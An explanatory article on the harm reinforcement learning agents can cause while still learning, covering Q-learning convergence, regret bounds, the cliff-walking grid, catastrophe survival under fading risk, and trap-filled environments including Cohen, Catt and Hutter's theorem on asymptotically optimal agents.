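# Risk during learning that converged-policy analyses ignore

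## What a convergence guarantee promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Much of the field's theory concerns where this process ends. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that the agent's estimates or behaviour will approach the best possible ones if learning continues long enough.

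Risk during learning is the harm an agent can do before it finishes learning. A robot that will eventually walk well may fall down the stairs many times first, and a program that will eventually choose the right drug may give many patients the wrong one. Theorems about the end of learning leave this harm out, as do AI safety arguments that start from an agent that has already finished learning.

### A grid with a cliff

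A standard teaching example, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, is a grid of four rows and twelve columns with a cliff along one side. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Each square where the agent can stand is a *state*, and the four *actions* in each state are a step up, down, left or right. Each step gives a *reward* of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to the goal.

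A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Under one policy for this grid, the agent goes up one square, moves to the right along the edge of the cliff and steps down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. Under another, it goes up to the top row first and takes 17 steps.

Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual method is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward expected from there on. If the agent walks along the edge and γ = 0.9, the square next to the goal has a value of −1, the square before it has −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and the start has about −7.5. The value of an action is the reward for taking it once plus the discounted value of the state it leads to,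 so a step off the cliff has a value of −100 + 0.9 × (−7.5), or about −107. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest value in every state, which here is the walk along the edge.

The states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Each move in the grid has only one possible result, but in general both the next state and the reward can be random.

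### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning is an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and its convergence theorem is the classic of the field. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state s and an action a. The number is its current estimate of that action's value. After each step the agent changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

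Here r is the reward the agent has received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The step size α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose every entry begins at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps off the cliff from some square, the entry for that step falls to −50, and a second fall from the same square takes it to about −75. The table stores each state-action pair separately, so the entry for stepping off from the next square stays at zero. This grid has eleven pairs that end in the cliff: ten steps down and one step right from the start.

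Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must use a look-up table of this kind. (Q-learning may fail to converge with other ways of storing the estimates, so the theorem does not carry over to agents built on neural networks.) The two conditions that matter most here concern the agent's experience:

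- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The second condition requires the step size to shrink at the right rate. A step size of 1/n on the nth try satisfies it. A constant step size of 0.1 does not, because the estimate keeps jumping with every random reward. A step size of 1/n² shrinks too fast. The steps add up to only about 1.6, so learning can stall before it has corrected a bad starting estimate. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) points out that if each step size is at most 1, their sum can be infinite only if there are infinitely many of them. The step-size condition therefore implies the first condition.

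Watkins and Dayan called the requirement of infinitely many tries the most important condition in the theorem. They acknowledged that it is a strong condition but said that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under a weaker one. Because rewards can be random, any finite run of bad results might be bad luck.

The convergence guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the harmful ones. The agent therefore has to keep taking the eleven steps that lead off the cliff, even after it has fallen a thousand times.

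How much harm this means in practice depends on how the agent explores, which is to say how it takes actions to learn from them rather than because they look best now. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, described schedules that let exploration fade while the agent still tries everything infinitely often. Under one schedule, the agent picks a random action with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.8 and four actions, an agent on one of the edge squares would take about three exploratory steps off the cliff in its first million visits to that square, and between four and five in its first billion. The total grows without limit, but very slowly. At the other extreme, Singh and colleagues note that an agent that acts completely at random forever also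 satisfies the condition. Its table converges to the optimal values but its behaviour never improves, because the convergence guarantee covers only the table.

The theorem also doesn't restrict where the tries take place. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps need not form a continuous sequence, so the data could come from a simulator or old records. If the data come from one agent in the real world, that agent must be able to return to every state. Singh and colleagues assume this, and the grid allows it, since a fall only deducts 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. A single agent could not meet the condition in an environment with a trap, such as a cliff that destroys the agent.

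### What a regret bound adds

The theorem above sets no limit on how long learning takes. It would hold even if the table took longer than the age of the universe to become useful. Q-learning can be very slow with a common exploration rule, ε-greedy, which takes the action that looks best except with a small probability ε, when it picks one at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where Q-learning with this rule needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length. If the table starts at zero, the loss can reach the order of A to the power H/2, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, which is about a million for four actions and twenty steps.

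*Regret* puts a number on this kind of loss. It is the reward lost over a learning run compared with following the best policy from the start. For episodes k = 1 to K, with policy π_k in use in episode k and optimal policy π*, it is

Regret(K) = Σ [V(π*) − V(π_k)]

where V is the expected total reward of an episode. In the grid, without discounting, the best policy earns −13. If the agent's policy in its fifth episode earns −40 on average, that episode adds 27 to the regret.

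A regret bound is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the length of the run, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Jin and colleagues proved such a bound for a version of Q-learning. With S states and T total steps, its regret is at most on the order of √(H³SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also showed that no algorithm can do better than the order of √(H²SAT) in general. Because of the square root, the bound on total loss roughly doubles when the run is four times as long. For a run of a given length, a regret bound gives a ceiling on the total loss that holds with high probability, which a convergence theorem alone does not provide.

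The improved algorithm achieves its bound by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried the action and shrinks with each try, so the agent seeks out untried actions instead of reaching them by chance. In the cliff grid, untried steps over the edge also get the bonus. Efficient exploration of this kind therefore makes the falls happen early and systematically but does not prevent them.

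Regret is also a sum, so it doesn't show how the loss is spread. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, give the example of drug treatment, where a regret bound cannot distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects. They show that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound may still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, if those patients arrive rarely enough. They also prove that an algorithm must take each action infinitely often, including the bad ones, to keep expected regret sublinear on every *bandit problem*, a problem with a single state and a few actions. The same condition appeared for Q-learning. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, which excludes clinical trials.

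Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger guarantee, which limits, for every size of error at once, the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is worse than optimal by more than that amount. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that even this allows a terrible policy at some late but finite time. Their own guarantee limits the loss in every round, and the limit falls as the rounds go by. Algorithms that permanently discard actions once the evidence against them is good enough can achieve it at close to the best possible rate, but algorithms that rely on optimism about rarely tried actions, like Jin and colleagues' bonus-based method, cannot, at least in bandit problems.

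This is the closest of these guarantees to what a safety engineer would ask for. It prevents relapses late in learning, but it is weak early on. Liu and colleagues prove that the ceiling cannot fall faster than about 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. With four actions, a 5 percent chance of failure and the unstated constant in their formula set to 1, the ceiling for a simple elimination algorithm stays above the largest possible loss for roughly the first thirty rounds, so it rules out nothing in that time.

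### Safety of the path and safety of the limit

A *converged-policy analysis* considers an agent's behaviour only under its optimal or limiting policy. In the cliff grid, the optimal policy follows the edge and every move goes where the agent intends, so under this analysis the agent never falls.

People argue this way for two good reasons. The first is that it is tractable. An optimal policy is the solution to a set of equations, and for a small problem one can find it by hand, whereas a learning run is a random sequence of policies that depends on the starting estimates, the step sizes and the exploration rule. The second is that the answer does not depend on the learning algorithm. Regehr and Ayoub remark that how a Q-learning agent chooses its actions should not matter so long as its experience covers all the states and actions well enough. This independence is a great advantage for reasoning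 about agents that nobody has built yet, and the theorems on whether optimal policies tend to seek power rely on it.

The independence from the algorithm holds only if exploration decays to zero, though. Drake University's *RL q learning* reports results for two algorithms on the cliff problem, both with a constant 10 percent chance of a random action. Q-learning finds the values of the optimal policy and sends the agent along the edge, where it occasionally falls off. The chance of a random step down is 2.5 percent on each edge square, so an agent that takes one step on each of ten edge squares falls at least once about 22 percent of the time. The second algorithm, Sarsa, updates its table using the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random, while Q-learning uses the best available action. Sarsa's estimates therefore include the falls caused by exploring near the edge, so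 it learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid and receives more reward than Q-learning while the algorithms run.

Singh and colleagues give a three-state example in which exploration changes which of two actions is slightly better. Without exploration, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. Singh and colleagues also prove that Sarsa still reaches the optimal policy if exploration fades in the right way, which is the case that a converged-policy analysis describes.

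We can ask whether a learning agent does harm while it learns (safety of the path) and whether the policy it ends with does harm (safety of the limit). The answers are independent, and all four combinations are possible in the cliff grid.

| | Safe limit | Unsafe limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe path** | The agent learns in an accurate simulator and moves to the real grid only after exploration has stopped. | The agent learns in a simulator that has solid ground in place of the cliff, and the finished policy walks straight off the real edge. |
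| **Unsafe path** | The agent learns on the real grid with fading exploration. It falls often at first and hardly ever later. | Someone enters the cliff penalty as +100. The agent falls while it explores, then settles on falling again and again. |

The row and the column depend on different facts. The limit is bad when the reward is wrong or when the agent is trained in a different setting from the one where it is used, and a better exploration rule fixes neither problem. The path is bad when the agent has to find out about real harm by causing it, which can happen even with a correct reward. In the lower left cell, the designer has specified the goal correctly. The reward includes the −100 penalty from the first step, but the agent can learn of it only by falling, unless someone supplies the knowledge beforehand or restricts what the agent may try.

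## How harm adds up before a policy settles

A learning agent can become perfectly safe in the limit and still be almost certain to cause a disaster while learning. The chance of a disaster depends on how fast the risk falls.

### Two schedules of falling risk

Suppose that learning goes in rounds, and let p_t be the chance of a catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The agent survives through round N only if it avoids catastrophe in every round, so its chance of survival is a product. Counting from t = 2 (the first schedule below would give a chance of 1 at t = 1), this is

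(1 − p_2) × (1 − p_3) × … × (1 − p_N)

The rounds need not be independent, because each p_t already takes the earlier rounds into account.

Take p_t = 1/t. Each factor is then (t − 1)/t, and every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

By round 100, the risk has fallen to 1 percent per round, but the chance that the agent has lasted that long is also 1 percent. That chance approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

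Now take p_t = 1/t². Each factor is (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², so the product splits into two. The (t − 1)/t parts multiply to 1/N as before. The (t + 1)/t parts are 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (N + 1)/N, which multiply to (N + 1)/2. The full product is therefore (N + 1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. Half of the agents on this schedule never have a catastrophe, however long they run. Among the other half, two thirds have theirs in round 2 or 3.

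In both cases p_t goes to zero and the policy converges to perfect safety. A converged-policy analysis therefore gives the same result for both schedules, although catastrophe is certain under one and has an even chance of happening under the other.

They differ in the sum of their risks, P = p_2 + p_3 + …. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the agent's chance of surviving forever is at least 1 − P. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), that chance is also at most e^(−P). If P is infinite, as it is for 1/t, the agent is certain to have a catastrophe eventually. If P is finite and no single round is certain to be fatal, the agent has some chance of surviving forever.

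A finite sum is not enough for safety, though. For 1/t², the sum is about 0.64, so the chance of survival is between 36 and 52 percent. Keeping P under 0.01 is enough to keep the chance of catastrophe under 1 percent for a whole run. Over 10,000 rounds, that means an average risk below one in a million per round.

Suppose practice in a simulator lets the agent begin its real work at round 100. Under the 1/t² schedule, this head start raises its chance of surviving forever from 50 to 99 percent. Under the 1/t schedule, its chance of surviving through round N is 99/N, so half of such agents fail by round 198, and the chance of surviving forever is still zero.

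The Q-learning theorem requires exploration whose probabilities add up to infinity, as they do under the 1/t schedule. Singh and colleagues proved that their fading schedule meets this requirement by showing that an agent takes an action infinitely often if the chances of taking it add up to infinity over the visits to a state. With c = 0.8 and four actions, their schedule gives a 0.2/n chance of a random step off the cliff on the nth visit to an edge square. If a fall destroyed the agent, about 5 percent of agents would survive a million visits to one such square, and about 1.4 percent would survive a billion.

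### Harms that add up and harms that end the run

Most accidents do not end the run. A delivery robot that scrapes a wall may need a repair but carries on, so its owner's total repair cost is what matters. The table shows both schedules for both kinds of harm. The survival columns assume the first accident ends the run, and the other columns give the expected number of accidents if the agent continues after each one.

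| Rounds N | Survival, p_t = 1/t | Expected accidents, p_t = 1/t | Survival, p_t = 1/t² | Expected accidents, p_t = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 55% | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.5 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 13.4 | 50% | 0.64 |

Thirteen accidents in a million rounds is an excellent record if each one only scrapes a wall, but the same schedule is unworkable if a single accident ends the run.

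In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by the product of its payoffs while it learns, not by the payoff of its final policy. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They object that sublinear regret, the usual goal, allows arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes so long as the average loss per round goes to zero. For example, under the 1/t schedule, the average risk over 1,000 rounds is only about 0.65 percent per round, but the chance of surviving them all is one in a thousand.

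Their own goal is for the *total* chance of catastrophe, beyond what a trusted supervisor would have incurred, to go to zero as the planned length T of the run grows. The total cannot shrink during a run, so an agent with a longer run ahead of it has to be more careful from the first round. For example, if it keeps its added risk at 1/T² in every round, the total is about 1/T, which is 1 percent for a run of 100 rounds and 0.1 percent for a run of 1,000.

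Harm can be permanent and still add up. A program that chooses drugs may permanently injure one patient after another and keep choosing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, interpret the sum as the total amount of irreversible damage and use the product for a single catastrophic event. So the choice between sum and product depends on whether the agent can still do its job after the harm, rather than on how bad the injury is. When the risks are tiny, the choice hardly matters, because the chance of at least one accident nearly equals the expected number of accidents. The two measures differ noticeably once the sum gets anywhere near 1.

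Neither measure is easy to estimate from experience because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, never its probability. A record of 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of 0.3 percent per round. At that risk, only one agent in twenty would avoid a catastrophe over the next 1,000 rounds.

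### The cliff grid, step by step

In Sutton and Barto's cliff grid, harm adds up because the agent carries on after a fall. In *Cliff Walking*, the version in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, the agent can stand on 37 squares (the start and the 36 in the upper three rows). With four actions on each square, the table has 148 entries.

Sutton and Barto ran both Q-learning and Sarsa on this grid without discounting. Sarsa's update rule is the Q-learning rule with the maximum replaced by the entry for a′, the action the agent actually takes next:

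Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

To see the difference, suppose the agent steps right from one edge square to the next, then steps off the cliff at random. Both algorithms start from the same correct table and use a step size α of 0.5. The second square is seven steps from the goal, so its entry for moving right is −7. Its entry for stepping down is −100 − 13 = −113. The first square's entry for moving right is −8.

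- Q-learning computes −1 + (−7) = −8 and leaves the entry as it was. The random step down plays no part in it.
- Sarsa computes −1 + (−113) = −114 and moves the entry halfway there, to −61. The agent will now prefer to leave the edge at this square.

A single bad draw exaggerates the effect, but the effect remains after averaging. With 10 percent random exploration, the 2.5 percent chance of a random step down lowers Sarsa's average target by 0.025 × 106, or about 2.7 points, for each edge square. Over ten edge squares, that adds up to about 27 points, while the route along the top row takes only four extra steps.

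The start has a fatal move too, so the walk along the edge passes eleven such squares rather than ten, and the chance of at least one fall in a crossing is

1 − 0.975^11 ≈ 24 percent

The true figure is slightly higher, because a random step up or back sends the agent over some squares twice. On the longer route along the top row, the agent has only one possible fatal move, at the start, unless a run of random steps carries it down to the edge.

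These figures largely explain the reward curves in Sutton and Barto's book, which show the reward per episode over 500 episodes. Both curves start at about −100 or worse and climb steeply, then Sarsa levels off at roughly −25 and Q-learning at roughly −50. A Q-learning agent that falls in 24 percent of its crossings falls about 0.32 times for each time it reaches the goal. Those falls lower the reward by 32 points per episode, and the 13 steps of the walk plus the abandoned attempts bring the total to about −47, before counting detours. The same calculation for the top row gives about −20.

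If exploration stops after training, the order reverses. The Q-learning agent walks along the edge in 13 steps and never falls, while the Sarsa agent takes a longer, 17-step route. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random exploration and then evaluate them without it. Evaluated this way, the Q-learning agent would score −13, the best possible result, and the score would not include the roughly 160 falls that 500 episodes on the edge produce.

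The evaluation is that clean only because every move in the grid has a predictable result. In Gymnasium's slippery version, the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction, so an agent on the edge can keep falling after exploration has stopped.

### Where the falls come from

Random exploratory actions cause some of the falls. Once Q-learning's table is right, they cause all the remaining falls in the ordinary grid, and the exploration rate directly determines how many there are. Raising the share of random actions to 30 percent increases the chance of a fall per crossing from 24 to 58 percent. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* likewise finds that more exploration worsens performance in this grid, and adds that exploration has little benefit here because there is a single goal and no inferior one to get stuck at. The grid is therefore a somewhat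 unfavourable case for exploration, and in tasks with hidden rewards, exploration that causes the same falls might bring more benefit.

Fading exploration helps in the long run. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared a constant exploration rate of 10 percent with a rate of 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, and every algorithm tested on the cliff grid earned more reward with the fading rate. But the fading rate starts at 100 percent, so on any one edge square it causes more random falls in total than the constant rate for about the first 370 visits. By 10,000 visits it has caused about 50, compared with 250 for the constant rate.

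Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa converges under certain kinds of exploration that never fade, but the proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero. They admit that this is somewhat self-contradictory, because in the limit the agent still explores but can no longer learn from it.

Wrong value estimates cause falls even when the agent never acts at random. Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. Every reward in the grid is negative, so actions the agent has tried get negative entries, while untried actions stay at zero and rank higher. So the agent tries all four actions in its first four visits to a square, including any fatal one. One fall takes that action's entry to −50 or lower, and since no square is more than 14 steps from the goal, the agent never picks that action again. It ends up on the shortest path after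 exactly eleven falls, one from each square with a fatal move.

Switching to Sarsa would not prevent these falls, because the two update rules are identical without exploration, as Singh and colleagues note. They also warn that an agent that doesn't explore will not, in general, find the best policy. This agent finds it because the results of its actions are certain and its starting value of zero is higher than any true value.

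Random rewards also introduce bias. Sutton and Barto give an example in which moving right ends the episode with a reward of zero, while moving left leads to a state with many actions, each with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving left is always a mistake. But if there are ten such actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest reward will be about +1.4 on average. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to value that state, so lucky rewards make moving left look better than it is, and the agent strongly prefers it early in learning.

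The remaining source of harm is a bad intermediate policy, which the agent can pass through on its way to a better one even when it isn't deliberately exploring. With a table of estimates, this is hard to tell apart from the harm of wrong estimates, since each update changes a single entry and a policy can only be as bad as the entries along its route. It becomes a separate problem when a neural network replaces the table, because all situations then share the same weights and an update meant for one can change what the agent does in others.

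In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often an update changes the action that looks best, using two deep Q-learning agents that play Atari video games. A single update changed that action in about 9 percent of states for one agent and 6 percent for the other. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states, and the median guess was 1,000. In the game Pong, each update still changed the action in about 5 percent of states after the score had stopped improving. Most of these changes disappeared when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear function, while holding the training data fixed made little difference.

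Churn can also make an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues switched off random actions after the first 2 percent of training, and in many games the agent learned about as well as before. When they kept random actions off and also made the agent act on an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance often collapsed. So setting the exploration rate to zero does not restrict a deep learning agent to behaviour that someone has already approved, because any update may give it an untested policy.

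Churn may still be safer than random exploration where some actions are deadly, since Schaul and colleagues expect it to favour actions that look almost as good as the best one. Their experiments used networks of at most 5.5 million parameters and measured changes in actions and game scores. They show that unplanned policies are common in this kind of training, but not how much harm those policies do.

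## Exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

After a fall in the cliff grid, the agent can always try again. Most learning theory depends on a second chance of this kind.

### Why learning theory assumes a way back

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from every state to every other state by following some policy, so no mistake is permanent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) found that nearly all work on sequential decisions still assumes, explicitly or not, that the agent can recover from any error.

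A simple example shows why theorists need the assumption. An agent is in a room with two doors, A and B. Behind one door, it will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever. Behind the other is a *trap*, a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and there it will receive 0 forever. The agent receives no reward in the room, and it can find out what is behind a door only by going through it.

Let p be the chance that the agent goes through door A at once. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if A is the good door and pT if B is. The two add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and waiting in the room only adds to the regret. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that tosses a coin loses 500 points on average in either case, while an agent that always picks A loses nothing if A is the good door and 1,000 points if B is.

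*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this kind to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when traps are possible, even with only two possible environments. Plaut and colleagues call this example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A better algorithm would not help, because the only way to tell the two environments apart is to try an action that may be fatal.

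Kosoy describes two common ways to avoid the problem. Some researchers assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide the run into episodes, and either return the agent to the start after each one or compare it only with what was still possible when the episode began. Under that comparison, an agent that enters a trap in the first episode has no regret in any later one. Kosoy adds that algorithms built for sublinear regret in broad enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or with a spacecraft.

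*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker condition than ergodicity, called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value they can expect after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. The paper proves that in such an environment, an agent whose policy's value approaches the best possible value also has sublinear regret, given some conditions on how it discounts. With the usual constant discount factor, though, recoverability is a very strong assumption, because the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow over time and so the environment has to allow ever faster recovery.

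Without recoverability, even an agent that knows everything can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose it can get a reward of 0.4 per step forever or take an exit that gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the optimal policy takes the exit. Over 1,000 steps, it collects a total reward of 1 instead of 400.

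Kosoy concludes that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge of the environment. For any task people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set a goal that sounds more modest than low regret. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after the history h, which is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far, and let V^π(h) be the value of the agent's own policy π after that history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are on the same scale, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever. For a given class of environments, there are two versions of the goal:

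- The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero over time in every environment in the class.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment in the class.

The weak version allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the fraction of steps they occupy goes to zero. In an example from Leike and colleagues, an agent chooses between an action that always gives reward 0 and one that always gives reward 1, and it picks the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its mistakes become so rare, with 20 in the first million steps, that its average gap goes to zero. But the gap is at least 1 − γ at every mistake, so the behaviour does not meet the strong version.

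Both versions compare the agent with the best policy *from the same history*. In the room with two doors, V* is 1 before the agent moves. Once the agent has gone through the wrong door, V* and the value of its own policy are both 0, so it counts as optimal from then on, even though its regret keeps growing by 1 per step.

Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent that deliberately walks into an inescapable "hell" is optimal under their definitions, and they thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions the problem as one reason for assuming ergodicity. Leike and colleagues go further, arguing that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and forces it to explore them, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

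### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They prove that, under one assumption about the agent's actual environment, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for no longer being able to reach destruction.

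The meaning of destruction is deliberately left open. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes. The theorem covers any event definable in terms of the agent's history, so it also applies to harm to other people if that harm shows up in what the agent observes.

The assumption, called *No Heaven*, is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the value never rises above about 0.53. The assumption rules out only rewards that stay near the maximum forever, and an agent that had found such rewards could safely stop exploring.

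The argument depends mainly on the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps coming up, and a program could carry out some behaviour of any fixed length, then with probability 1 the agent will carry out that behaviour from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent jumps off a certain low roof three times, survives, and never jumps again, although it keeps passing the roof. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth jump and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is also computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too. Since the agent never makes the fourth jump, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second one, jumping would have a value of 1 every time the agent passes the roof, but the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of the agent's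 own policy below 1 by a fixed margin. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other finite number of jumps.

The argument extends by induction to behaviours that take several steps. If the agent begins a two-step behaviour infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing it. One can then imagine an environment where completing it once more leads to heaven, which gives the same contradiction.

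To complete the proof of the theorem, suppose destruction stays accessible, meaning that the agent keeps encountering a situation in which some behaviour would destroy it with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent tries that behaviour infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero. If ε is 0.1 percent, the chance is at most 37 percent after 1,000 tries and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. The agent can escape eventual destruction only if such situations stop recurring, in which case it is incapacitated.

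Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. With these agents, the event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. In the second case, opportunities for it may continue but no longer make up a steady share of the agent's time.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomized agent, Inq, that achieves this as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers exploratory expeditions of every length. It has only a finite amount of information to gain, so its rate of exploration falls to zero.

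In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, because they explored until they fell into traps.

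### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A sensible agent need not be asymptotically optimal. A *Bayes-optimal* agent, for example, starts with a prior probability for each environment it considers possible, updates these probabilities as it learns, and follows the policy with the highest expected value. It explores only when it expects exploring to lead to higher value.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always pays 0.5. The uncertain action either pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to the uncertain action paying 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step i = 0, 1, 2, …. So the prior probability that the uncertain action pays 1 from the start is 1/4.

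If the agent always takes the safe action, the value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the uncertain action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it gets a reward of 1 and keeps choosing that action, for a value of 1. Otherwise, it gets nothing at the first step and 0.5 afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This beats 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early on.

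Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, which rules out every i up to 100. The prior probability of all later values of i adds up to only 1/204, so "forever" now has a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/204) = 102/103. Another try is worth 0.45 if the action never pays, and at most 1 if it does pay at some point. The expected value is therefore at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

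This is less than 0.5, so the agent should never try again. The agent learns nothing about the uncertain action by taking the safe one, so its beliefs and its decision don't change. By the same calculation, a failed try at step 9 would already end exploration permanently.

The drawback is that about once in 103 times, the uncertain action does start giving reward later, and the agent then receives 0.5 per step forever when it could have received 1. The theorem does not apply to this agent because it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same is true of AIXI, an idealised Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable given their theorem.

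Whether refusing to explore is reasonable depends on the agent's prior. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructed "dogmatic" priors that can keep a Bayes-optimal agent from ever taking an exploratory action, as long as its current policy earns a little. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step and believes that any change has a 95 percent chance of yielding zero reward forever and a 5 percent chance of yielding a reward of 1 per step forever. The expected reward from a change is only 0.05 per step, so the agent stays put and never sees evidence that could correct its belief. The problem is less severe in ergodic Markov decision processes, where Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved that a Bayes-optimal policy can reach the best possible average value in the long run.

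### How far the theorem reaches

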